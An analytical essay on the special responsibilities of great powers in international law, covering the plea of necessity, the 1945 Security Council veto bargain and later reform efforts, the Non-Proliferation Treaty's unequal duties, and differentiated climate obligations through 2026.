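On 4 August 1914, as German troops invaded Belgium, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told parliament that "necessity knows no law". Prussia had promised in 1839 to respect Belgium's neutrality. International lawyers have been wary of arguments from emergency ever since, but they have not ruled them out.

The modern version of the plea is in Article 25 of the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted them. Under Article 25, a state may plead necessity for breaking an international obligation only if it meets all of these conditions:

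- The act is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
- The act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.
- The obligation does not itself exclude the plea.
- The state has not contributed to the situation of necessity.

A state pleading necessity may invoke an interest of the whole international community, so in principle it could plead that it acted for everyone. But it couldn't use the plea to excuse aggression, because Article 26 of the Articles on State Responsibility rules out any excuse for breaking the most basic norms of international law.

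In 1989 Hungary suspended work on dams that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia on the Danube, fearing damage to nature and to Budapest's drinking water. The International Court applied these conditions strictly in 1997. It accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment, but rejected its plea of necessity because the dangers were too uncertain, Hungary had other ways of dealing with them, and it had helped to cause the situation. The judges added that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain enough, and that the state pleading necessity cannot be the sole judge of whether the conditions are met. A great power that warned of a new kind of catastrophe would therefore need good evidence that it was coming, and its plea would be harder to sustain if it had helped to create the danger.

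Sloane (2012), in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, doubts that even this narrow plea is securely established in customary law. In 1997 the Court cited only the Commission's draft as authority for it, and in 2001 the Commission cited the Court. Sloane also points out that national courts and legislatures can keep the plea under control, while international law has no reliable equivalents. He would keep necessity as a way to make competing interests explicit, and he rejects the older idea that states have a natural right to preserve themselves regardless of the consequences. His doubts about custom seem justified, but Article 25 is difficult to ignore now that several courts and tribunals have treated it as law.

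In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice rejected Britain's argument that urgency justified intervention. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy had swept the mines from Albanian waters against Albania's clearly expressed wishes, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers standing by. Britain argued that it had to secure the mines as evidence before somebody removed them. The Court unanimously found that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. The judges wrote that a right to intervene in this way "would be reserved for the most powerful States". They counted Albania's failure to carry out its duties as an extenuating circumstance, and their only remedy for the sweep was to declare it unlawful. The same judgment held that Albania had broken its duty to warn ships of the mines, but this breach did not give Britain a right to act on its own.

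A successful plea of necessity excuses a state's act but gives the state no authority to command others. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. Most people would excuse the break-in but still expect the hiker to pay for the broken window, and they would not think the hiker now owned the cabin. Article 27 applies much the same idea to states. A state that pleads necessity must comply with its obligation again as soon as the peril has passed, and it may have to pay compensation.

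In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and spilled large amounts of oil. After other measures failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No government protested, but this did not give Britain a general right to bomb foreign tankers, still less to tell Liberia how to run its merchant fleet. States that wanted a lasting right to intervene had to negotiate one, which they did in a 1969 convention. It allows a coastal state to act on the high seas against a grave and imminent danger of oil pollution. The state must normally consult the ship's home country first, keep its measures in proportion to the danger, and pay for any damage caused by excessive measures. Every coastal state that joins has the same right, whatever its size.

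## The 1945 bargain behind the Security Council

The permanent members of the Security Council have the best-known special responsibility in world politics. They hold it under a treaty that nearly every state has joined, but the first plans for the post-war order did not involve asking other states to agree.

### From peace by dictation to a general organisation

When Churchill met Roosevelt in August 1941, he wanted them to promise the world an "effective international organisation". Roosevelt preferred that the United States and Britain police the world alone, at least for the first years of peace, and agreed only to mention a wider system of security that might follow. By mid-1942 he had included the Soviet Union and China in this plan. He told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the four countries would "impose peace" and that every other country should disarm. He conceded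 that this would be "peace by dictation", but expected other countries to see its benefits eventually.

Morris, in *From 'Peace by Dictation' to International Organisation*, traces how the plan changed over the next two years. At Tehran in November 1943, Roosevelt proposed an advisory assembly of all members, an executive committee of ten that could only make recommendations, and a separate group of the four policemen, who could use force. State Department officials thought a council of only these four, answerable to nobody, would be "top heavy". By August 1944, when the four powers began talks at Dumbarton Oaks, the American draft had a single council of eleven, made up of the great powers and elected members. The Americans also dropped the idea of disarming everyone else. Roosevelt had once wanted small countries to have rifles and "nothing more dangerous", but he now wanted all peace-loving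 nations to keep forces for joint action.

Roosevelt's advisers had persuaded him that strength would not last without acceptance. Sumner Welles, a close adviser, argued that the original plan ignored the national pride of smaller countries and the legitimate duties of their governments. Even Molotov, who liked the plan, warned that it would hurt the prestige of countries such as France and Turkey. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, expected resentment if the great powers handed small nations a finished document to take or leave. Resentful countries would need constant policing, and the great powers would have to stay united to do it. Morris thinks the Cold War would quickly have ended a peace dictated in this way. Nobody can test this, but the United Nations did survive when its two strongest members fell out.

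The great powers still decided among themselves who belonged to their group. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took their own places for granted, then admitted China and France. Hull also wanted a place for Brazil, because of its size, its resources and its part in the war, but Britain and the Soviet Union refused and Roosevelt gave up the idea. After the Yalta conference in February 1945, Churchill told the House of Commons that the great powers had a special responsibility for peace and a duty "to serve the world and not to rule it".

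Peter Gowan, in an essay for New Left Review, rejects this account of a change of heart. He argues that Roosevelt always wanted a dictatorship of a few great powers and accepted elected members on the Council only for appearance. Gowan is right that the great powers kept the main decisions in their own hands. But the elected members had some power, because a decision needed seven of the eleven votes and the five permanent members could not act without at least two others, whereas Roosevelt's four policemen could have acted alone.

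### What the Charter gives and what it asks

Six articles of the UN Charter contain most of the bargain.

| Article | What it gives the permanent members | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | A seat on the Council that never comes up for election | No test of conduct or contribution |
| 24 | A share in the Council's primary responsibility for peace, and authority to act on behalf of all members | As part of the Council, to follow the UN's purposes and principles and report to the General Assembly |
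| 25 | A promise from every member to carry out the Council's decisions | The same promise, although each can veto a decision it dislikes |
| 27(3) | A veto over all decisions that are not procedural | To abstain on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which they are a party |
| 108 | A veto over any amendment to the Charter, by refusing to ratify it | No duty to ratify or to give reasons |
| 109 | The same veto over changes that a review conference proposes | To accept that other states can call such a conference without their consent |

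The rights in these articles are exact, but most of the duties are vague or belong to the Council as a whole. Ralph, Gifkins and Jarvis (2020), in *The United Kingdom's special responsibilities at the United Nations*, find little guidance in the Charter on how a permanent member should behave. Article 23 sets a stricter standard for elected members, requiring the General Assembly to consider what candidates have contributed to peace and security.

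The most demanding duty would have come from Article 43, under which all members promised to make armed forces available to the Council through special agreements. The planners expected the great powers to supply most of these forces. But the permanent members could not agree on the forces' size and make-up, and no state has ever concluded such an agreement. The permanent members therefore kept their privileges without taking on the heaviest duty meant to justify them.

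### The fight over the veto

Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the voting rule at Yalta. When delegates from the other countries debated it at San Francisco in May 1945, the discussion grew so heated that people compared the committee room to Madison Square Garden, the New York boxing venue, according to *The Yalta Voting Formula* (1945).

H. V. Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, led the opposition. He reluctantly accepted a veto over sanctions and force, where unity among the great powers mattered most, but he saw no good reason for a veto over attempts to settle disputes peacefully. Forde and Evatt (1945) told their government in *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* that one great power with no part in a dispute could stop the Council from helping to settle it, even if the other ten members and all the parties wanted that help. They reported that fourteen countries, including Canada, Brazil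 and Egypt, had strongly supported Australia in the debate, while only five had spoken up for the conference's four sponsors (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China). South Africa intended to vote for the rule, whatever its merits, to keep the great powers united.

Nobody was sure what the veto covered. Alexander Cadogan, a senior British diplomat, thought it did not cover investigations. The smaller states sent the sponsors 23 questions. The answer took more than two weeks, partly because the Soviet Union wanted to be able to veto even the Council's discussion of a dispute. President Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April, sent an envoy to Moscow, and Stalin dropped the demand.

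The sponsors replied on 7 June with a general statement, which the United Nations yearbook for 1946–47 prints in full. They confirmed that no single member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute. But contrary to Cadogan's view, they insisted on a veto over investigations, because an investigation might start a chain of events that ended in the use of force. They also wanted a veto over whether a matter was procedural. A permanent member could therefore veto a decision to treat a proposal as procedural and then veto the proposal itself, which became known as the double veto.

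The sponsors denied that they were claiming a new right, pointing out that every member of the League of Nations Council had been able to block most decisions. But the League's rule had applied to strong and weak members alike, whereas the new one took the veto away from everyone except the five permanent members.

Their best argument was that, because of their primary responsibilities, nobody could expect them to act on a matter as serious as peace and security after "a decision in which they had not concurred". This is a fair reason for a veto over orders that would send their soldiers to war, but a poor one for a veto over an inquiry or a recommendation, which commits no soldiers. The chain-of-events argument was meant to justify the veto in those cases too, but a permanent member could have let an inquiry go ahead and still vetoed the use of force at the end.

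Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Chifley*, had already predicted defeat. An amendment needed a two-thirds majority, and he expected that "under great pressure most countries will yield and hope for improvement in the future". In the early hours of 13 June the committee rejected his amendment by twenty votes to ten, with fifteen abstentions and five delegations absent. Evatt called this "remarkable evidence of general approval" for his position. He overstated his support, given the two-to-one vote against him, but Canada and Belgium had argued on his side before abstaining.

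The committee then adopted the voting rule itself by thirty votes to two, with fifteen abstentions. A delegate later told the United Nations General Assembly that Colombia and Cuba had the strength and good fortune to vote against it.

The Americans had left little doubt that there would be no Charter without the veto. Tom Connally of Texas, one of the two senators in their delegation, tore up a draft of the Charter in front of the other delegates, a scene he later described in his memoirs. Bisley, who misidentifies the senator as Arthur Vandenberg of Texas, explains that without the veto the Charter would have died in the United States Senate, as the League's founding treaty had. According to US State Department minutes from June, the secretary of state also meant to discuss "how to handle Mr. Evatt" and what to do about the Latin American delegations.

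This pressure makes the vote weaker evidence that other states approved of the veto, but it doesn't make their consent worthless. When critics suggested in 1946 that countries had abstained under pressure, several Latin American delegates resented the suggestion. Smaller countries also had good reasons to give way. The League had struggled without the United States, and a small country could reasonably prefer an unequal organisation that included all the great powers to an equal one that did not. The thirty votes show that most states accepted the veto as a condition of having the organisation, but not that they thought the condition fair.

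### What the smaller states got in return

The smaller states did better on the powers of the General Assembly. Article 10 lets the Assembly discuss anything within the scope of the Charter, including the powers and functions of the Security Council. *The San Francisco Conference* (2020) dates the agreement between Evatt and the five powers on this point to 20 June, six days before the signing. Article 14 lets the Assembly recommend ways to resolve any situation that might harm friendly relations among nations. But under Article 12, the Assembly may not make recommendations on a dispute that the Council is dealing with, unless the Council asks for them.

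Canada obtained Article 44, which a Dutch delegate summed up as "no military action without representation". If the Council wants troops from a country that is not a Council member, it must first let that country take part in decisions about their use. The article has had no effect because it depended on agreements under Article 43, which were never concluded. Article 51 mattered far more because it preserves the right of states to defend themselves and one another against an armed attack until the Council has acted. Other states can therefore lawfully help a victim even when a veto blocks the Council.

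The conference also made the Economic and Social Council a principal organ of the UN, as Australia had wanted, and refused to give the great powers permanent seats on it. Australia also had some influence on the criteria for elected members of the Security Council, though the Department of External Affairs (1945) in Canberra noted that the sponsors had proposed an amendment similar to Australia's.

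Most of these concessions gave smaller states more opportunity to speak or act without the Council, but none let them overrule a permanent member. The right to discuss anything has still been valuable, because the Assembly has used it to question the Council about its failures.

### Where the bargain is weakest

Some of the five questions have clearer answers than others. It is unusually clear who granted the role, since fifty states signed the Charter at San Francisco and every later member has accepted the same terms. The rights are just as clear, but the duty is harder to identify. Connally told other delegates in 1946 that the unanimity rule imposed a special responsibility on the great powers to reach agreement, but no article of the Charter obliges them to do so. By then, according to the Australian delegate, the Soviet Union had used its veto ten times, sometimes on matters of secondary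 importance.

Accountability is one of the two weakest points. For the UN's first 77 years, no rule required a permanent member to explain a veto to the Assembly, and the Assembly has never had the power to remove one from its seat. Permanent members do face informal pressure. Britain's claim to be a great power has weakened, and it helps to justify its seat by drafting many resolutions. Ralph and colleagues interviewed 29 diplomats from 13 countries about Britain and found that it can more easily persuade other countries to contribute to a peacekeeping mission if it is seen to carry a fair share of the burden. Countries that supply peacekeepers therefore have some influence over a permanent member that needs their help, but much less over one that only wants to block a resolution.

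The other weak point is how the Charter is amended. The UN has 193 members, so an amendment under Article 108 needs 129 ratifications, including those of all five permanent members. Any one of them can therefore block an amendment, which Evatt called a "veto in perpetuity". Australia had proposed that an amendment should take effect once two-thirds of the Assembly, including three of the five permanent members, had approved it twice.

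The smaller states did make it easier to call a conference to review the Charter. The sponsors had first suggested a vote of three-quarters of the Assembly, but Article 109 requires only two-thirds, together with any nine members of the Council (originally seven). The Assembly decided in 1955 to hold a conference "at an appropriate time" but has never held one. The delegates at San Francisco also declared that a state need not remain in the UN if the Assembly approved an amendment that then failed for lack of ratification. Other states are therefore free to leave if a permanent member blocks such an amendment, but leaving would hurt most of them more than it would hurt the permanent member.

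The obstacles are not always as great as they look. In 1963 the Assembly voted to add four elected seats to the Council. France and the Soviet Union voted against the change and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all four ratified it within two years. They apparently did not want to defy a large majority that included many newly independent countries. But the reform did not change their own seats or vetoes.

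States have also altered the bargain through practice. Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which, read literally, would let any of them block a decision by abstaining. *The Yalta Voting Formula* noted in 1945 that the conference had left this point unsettled. The Council soon began to let decisions pass despite such abstentions, and the change succeeded because it took away no power the five wanted to keep. The International Court of Justice accepted this reading in 1971. A permanent member can now let a resolution pass without endorsing it, which makes the veto somewhat less obstructive.

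### A second duty and calls for restraint

In 2005 world leaders at a UN summit endorsed the responsibility to protect. Each state accepted a duty to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. The states also said they were ready to act through the Security Council, case by case, if a government manifestly failed in that duty.

Morris, in *The Responsibility to Protect and the Great Powers*, argues that this gave the permanent members a second special responsibility, which can conflict with their older duty to keep international order. Forceful action against a government that is killing its own people might save many lives, but it might also provoke a confrontation with a great power that supports that government. Morris thinks the five have largely agreed in opposing limits on the veto, despite quarrelling bitterly over particular crises,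 because they want to be free to weigh one duty against the other. The conflict is real, but a state that merely wants to shield an ally can also use it as a respectable excuse, and outsiders often can't tell which motive is the true one. The summit enlarged the permanent members' responsibilities but added no way to enforce them.

States have called for restraint in using the veto almost since it was created. In 1946, the Australian Delegation to the United Nations reported on a Peruvian draft resolution that asked for such restraint. In the best-known recent version, France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity. At least fifty states would first have to ask the secretary-general to confirm that the situation was grave enough. A permanent member could still use its veto if its national interest was at stake.

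The exception is the proposal's main weakness, because a government can find a national interest in almost any crisis. France also had little to lose, as it had not cast a veto since 1989. A group of about twenty states proposed a similar code, under which the permanent members would not veto a "credible" resolution to end atrocities. Governments would probably disagree about which resolutions were credible in the very cases where the code was needed.

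Inis Claude offered a deeper objection when he compared the veto to a fuse, which cuts the current before a surge can do damage. If the Council could authorise action against the firm opposition of a great power, it might start a much larger war. This is a strong argument for keeping the veto where great powers might otherwise fight. It is less convincing against the French–Mexican proposal, a promise of restraint that each permanent member applies for itself, since a member that feared a war could still vote no. The proposal avoids the danger Claude described only by leaving each member to judge its own case.

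### The debate after each veto

Under the most successful reform of the veto so far, permanent members are asked only to explain their vetoes. The General Assembly adopted the reform, proposed by Liechtenstein, without a vote on 26 April 2022, two months after Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. The Assembly's president must now call a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless the Assembly is already meeting in an emergency session on the same subject. The state that cast the veto goes to the top of the list of speakers, and the Assembly invites the Council to submit a special report before the debate.

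The first of these debates took place in June 2022, after China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea. Both countries explained their vetoes and other states criticised them, but the sanctions remained blocked. The United States has since faced similar debates about its vetoes on Gaza.

The new rule provides information but imposes no penalty. No permanent member has to attend, and the Assembly cannot cancel a veto. Even so, the rule made a real change without amending the Charter. The permanent members could not veto it because it relies on the Assembly's right to discuss the Council's work, which Evatt and his allies had won in 1945.

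### Council reform in 2026

Changing who sits on the Council is much harder. Africa has 54 UN members but no permanent seat. The African Union wants at least two, with the same rights as existing ones, including the veto for as long as it exists. South Africa is pressing this position in the long-running negotiations among governments, according to allAfrica's *SA Pushes for Permanent African Representation On UN Security Council* (2026). In 2024 the United States supported two permanent African seats, but without a veto.

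At the General Assembly in September 2026, African leaders again demanded permanent seats on the Security Council. They complained that they have no permanent voice on wars that affect their populations, such as those in Ukraine and Iran (Magome, *A (permanent) seat at the table of power*, 2026). Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, which want permanent seats themselves, also backed one for Africa. Their foreign ministers said that the Council could not effectively carry out its core responsibility for peace (allAfrica, *Brazil, Germany, 2 Others Back Permanent African Seat On UN Security Council*, 2026). In effect, they argued that the present members were failing in the duty that justified their privileges, though as candidates they had an interest in saying so.

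New permanent members would make the Council more representative and give more regions a reason to accept its decisions. They would not make it more accountable, because they too would never face re-election. If they also received the veto, more states could block a resolution, and more would have to ratify any later reform.

The five permanent members disagree about whom to admit. Russia favours countries from Africa and Asia and opposes more seats for the West, which would count against Germany and probably Japan. In September, *Масса вето* (Севрюк and Костина, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, reported that negotiators expected the first agreements by the end of the year, with meetings due in December. All five permanent members would still have to ratify any new permanent seat.

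## Unequal duties in the nuclear and climate treaties

The five permanent members of the Security Council have another privilege under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, because they are the only parties that do not have to renounce nuclear weapons. The climate treaties, which began in 1992, are unequal in the opposite direction, because they give the heaviest duties to the countries best able to carry them. Nearly every state joined the nuclear and climate treaties, and both have since lost some support.

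### The nuclear exchange

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. The drafts mentioned nuclear disarmament only in the preamble. The two governments made it a duty after Mexico, Sweden and other states without nuclear weapons pressed them to do so.

Five articles in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text on the website of the UN's disarmament office, contain most of the exchange:

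- Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to acquire them.
- Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states may not make, receive or otherwise acquire such weapons.
- Under Article III, non-nuclear-weapon states must accept safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency makes sure that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.
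- Under Article IV, all parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others with it must do so.
- Under Article VI, every party must negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, may build reactors and enrich uranium, but inspectors must be able to account for the material. The United States has no such duty. It and Britain nevertheless offered to open civilian plants to inspection because other industrial countries feared that being inspected would put them at a commercial disadvantage.

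Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. These are now the five permanent members of the Security Council, but in 1968 the Nationalists still held China's seat, and they signed the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state even though the communist government in Beijing had the bomb. France and China did not ask for nuclear-weapon status and joined the treaty only in 1992.

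A non-nuclear state's strongest reason to join was often concern about its neighbours. Argentina and Brazil both had ambitious nuclear programmes, and each had more to fear from a bomb in the other's hands than from the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers. When Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, each gave the other a promise that inspectors could check. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the treaty is part of the reason, along with alliances and cost.

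The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines the duties of states without nuclear weapons much more precisely than those of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. Inspectors can find out whether a state without nuclear weapons has hidden uranium, but Article VI, which requires parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament, sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. The UN Charter is similarly vague about the duties of the Security Council's permanent members.

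### India's refusal

India was an early supporter of a non-proliferation treaty, but it wanted one that also restricted the growth of existing arsenals. In 1965 it and seven other non-aligned countries persuaded the General Assembly that a treaty should contain "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Indian diplomats argued that nuclear weapons proliferate both by spreading to new countries and by multiplying in the countries that already have them. The 1968 text banned the spread to new countries but required only negotiations about existing arsenals. India abstained when the Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, and it has never signed.

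India also had a security motive. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, China had tested a nuclear bomb two years later, and India had failed to obtain a satisfactory guarantee of protection from the other nuclear powers. As with Brazil in 1907, it is hard to tell how much of India's position came from principle and how much from self-interest.

In 1974 India exploded a device that it described as peaceful, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India tested weapons openly in 1998, and Pakistan did the same within weeks. Neither can join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a nuclear-weapon state, because the treaty limits that status to states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Changing the date would require an amendment under Article VIII, which needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and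 every party on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Without an amendment, India could join only by disarming, as South Africa did in 1991 after dismantling six bombs.

In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed, at American urging, to trade with India even though it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supporters argued that this brought more of India's civilian reactors under inspection. But it also gave India much of what Article IV of the treaty offers countries that renounce nuclear weapons, without requiring India to renounce them. Countries that had kept their promise to forgo nuclear weapons could reasonably question what they had gained by it.

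### An unlimited treaty and an unfinished duty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which Article X required a conference to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. This gave the non-nuclear states some leverage, because they could have made each renewal depend on progress towards disarmament. But if the treaty had expired, their neighbours would also have been freed from their commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons.

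On 11 May 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. In return, the nuclear-weapon states agreed to principles that included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, more thorough reviews every five years, and work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Governments completed a test-ban treaty in 1996, but the United States has not ratified it and it has never entered into force. The Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction. By agreeing to a permanent extension, the non-nuclear states gave up their leverage in exchange for promises that the nuclear-weapon states could delay keeping.

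A year later they gained a legal argument from the International Court of Justice. The General Assembly had asked the Court, over the opposition of the United States, Britain, France and Russia, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on their main answer, according to the summary in the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). On the president's casting vote, the Court found that such acts would generally be unlawful, but it could not say whether they would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake.

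However, all fourteen judges, including one from each of the five nuclear-weapon states, agreed that states must "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion negotiations" leading to nuclear disarmament. The Court described Article VI as a duty to achieve a precise result, which goes further than the article's wording. *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* interprets this unanimity as common legal ground between nuclear and non-nuclear states. That common ground is narrow, since the judges set no date and the advisory opinion is not binding.

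The Chinese judge, Shi Jiuyong, objected that the Court had given legal weight to the policy of deterrence, which only some states follow. He argued that paying too much attention to the practice of materially powerful states would be contrary to sovereign equality.

In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to enforce the duty by bringing claims against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. In 2016 the Court dismissed those three cases without considering whether the countries had negotiated in good faith. It found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed its claims. The judges divided eight to eight on the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

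### A rival treaty and a third failed review

Many non-nuclear states eventually stopped waiting for the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to disarm. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its parties equally. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. No nuclear-armed state took part, so the ban does not bind any of them.

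Most members of the ban treaty had already renounced nuclear weapons in 1968 or later, so it changed their duties little. Its greater effect is that members, by joining, deny that the five recognized nuclear powers have any legitimate nuclear status, even a temporary one. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026 with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". The members also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

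Diplomats from 130 states reviewed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for four weeks in April and May 2026. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that they could not agree on the eight-page final document. One important reason was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on naming Iran, while Iran objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

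Many governments wanted the conference to express concern that the International Atomic Energy Agency's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran replied that two nuclear-armed states had bombed plants under international safeguards in a country without nuclear weapons. Both complaints concerned the treaty's bargain itself. Earlier conferences had failed over similar disputes. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement because of a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of nuclear weapons, which members had wanted since 1995.

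Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". The Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported that Moscow did not consider the lack of a final document a tragedy. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argued that these conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. Focusing less on regional issues might produce more final documents, but six months after the conference Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over the treaty's three main subjects: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

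The articles still bind every party when a conference fails to agree on a document. But the conferences give non-nuclear states a regular chance to question the five nuclear-weapon states about Article VI, and they have produced no agreed commitments since 2010. Nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, although, as Walt observed, a sense of duty may not be the reason. The last treaty limiting American and Russian weapons expired in February 2026.

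### Heavier duties for richer states

Climate negotiators began with a different kind of inequality. Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, every state has a duty to protect the environment, but what that duty requires depends on the state's circumstances. Article 3 of the founding climate treaty, the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), adds that developed countries "should take the lead".

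Article 4 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change gives different groups of states different duties. All parties must report their greenhouse-gas emissions and have programmes to deal with climate change. Annex I lists the industrial democracies of the time, together with Russia and other former communist countries in Europe. These states must also adopt policies to limit their emissions, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels. The richest of them, listed in Annex II, must help developing countries with money and technology.

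The principle also appears in the Rio Declaration, a political statement that 178 states adopted at the Earth Summit in June 1992. Principle 7 treats states differently because they have contributed unequally to environmental damage and because developed countries have more technology and money. These two reasons can apply to different countries. Singapore is rich but has emitted little over its history, whereas Ukraine has emitted a great deal and is much poorer.

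Susan Biniaz, who negotiated the corresponding clause of the climate convention for the United States, said in a 2002 talk that its ambiguity was deliberate (reproduced in the United States' *List of Annexes Accompanying the Written Comments*, 2024). Some developed countries felt guilty about their past emissions, while others denied responsibility for harm that nobody had understood at the time and said they would act first because they could afford to. Negotiators chose wording that supported both views, which helped them reach agreement but left later governments to argue over whether rich countries were making up for past harm or offering help.

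### Leadership without obligation

In 1992, the United States alone wanted to reopen the text of the Rio Declaration, according to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. No other country would support this, so the United States filed a written statement instead.

In its statement, the United States accepted that Principle 7 acknowledged a "special leadership role of developed countries", based on their wealth, expertise and capabilities. But it rejected any reading that implied international obligations or liabilities for itself, or "any diminution in the responsibilities of developing countries". It thus accepted developed countries' resources as a reason for their responsibility, but not the pressures their societies place on the global environment.

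A state that offers leadership on these terms decides for itself how much to do and when to stop. Other states may be disappointed if it does little, but they cannot accuse it of breaking a duty, because it has denied having one. Such leadership does not yet meet the accountability test for a special responsibility. The United States did accept more precise duties when it ratified the Framework Convention in October 1992 as an Annex I country. It therefore objected to a general principle that others might use to derive new obligations, not to every unequal duty.

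American governments of both parties have held to this position. Chee reported in June 2012, in *"Common but differentiated responsibilities" under threat*, that the United States had called for deleting the principle from the text of another Rio summit. *Reservation by the United States to guiding principle p)*, published by the UN's aviation body, ICAO, shows that the country has also repeatedly entered a reservation when ICAO's climate resolutions mention the principle. Other governments have sometimes left out the phrase to avoid disputes. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2025, ministers reaffirmed all the Rio principles without naming this one, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports it.

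### From Kyoto's list to Paris's pledges

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the principle in its strictest form. It set binding targets for 37 developed and former communist countries and the European Union, and no targets for developing countries. Those with targets had to reduce their emissions by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012.

The American Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States without setting commitments for developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada withdrew before the first period ended. Japan, New Zealand and Russia refused targets for a second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created the second period entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day that period ended.

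Biniaz thought the fixed list was probably a fatal flaw in the original convention. Mexico and South Korea were not in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, when negotiators drew up Annex I in 1992. Both joined the OECD within four years, but a country enters Annex I only if it agrees, and neither did. She contrasted this with the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which gave developing countries ten extra years to meet their obligations, but only while their consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals per person stayed below a certain level. A country that passed that level lost the extra time automatically, without negotiation.

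In written comments to the International Court, the United States (2024) reported that countries outside Annex I produced 71 per cent of greenhouse-gas emissions in 2022 and have caused nearly 70 per cent of the warming since 1992. It added that 99 of these countries had a higher income per person in 2022 than the poorest Annex I country had in 1990. These figures are good evidence that the Annex I list is out of date, but weaker evidence that the burden should be equal, because Annex I countries have only about a sixth of the world's people and still produced 29 per cent of emissions. The averages also hide large differences between countries, since the nine highest emitters per person in 2022 were all outside Annex I.

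Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country chooses its own target and submits a new one every five years, each more ambitious than the last. The agreement keeps the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities but adds the words "in the light of different national circumstances". In the final hours of the talks, American negotiators found that the draft obliged developed countries to continue taking the lead with economy-wide targets. They insisted on changing "shall" to "should", which made this leadership an expectation rather than a legal obligation, the same distinction they had made at Rio.

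Leclerc concluded, in a 2021 essay that the United States submitted to the Court, that the principle had become so vague that states had agreed on something meaningless. Despite this looser arrangement, the United States left the Paris Agreement for a second time in January 2026, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would also leave the Framework Convention. IDDRI's *The United States and the Rio heritage* reports that Washington complains of paying too much compared with Europe or China, but identifies a deeper ideological rejection of the vision that governments agreed on at Rio.

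### The Court's climate opinion

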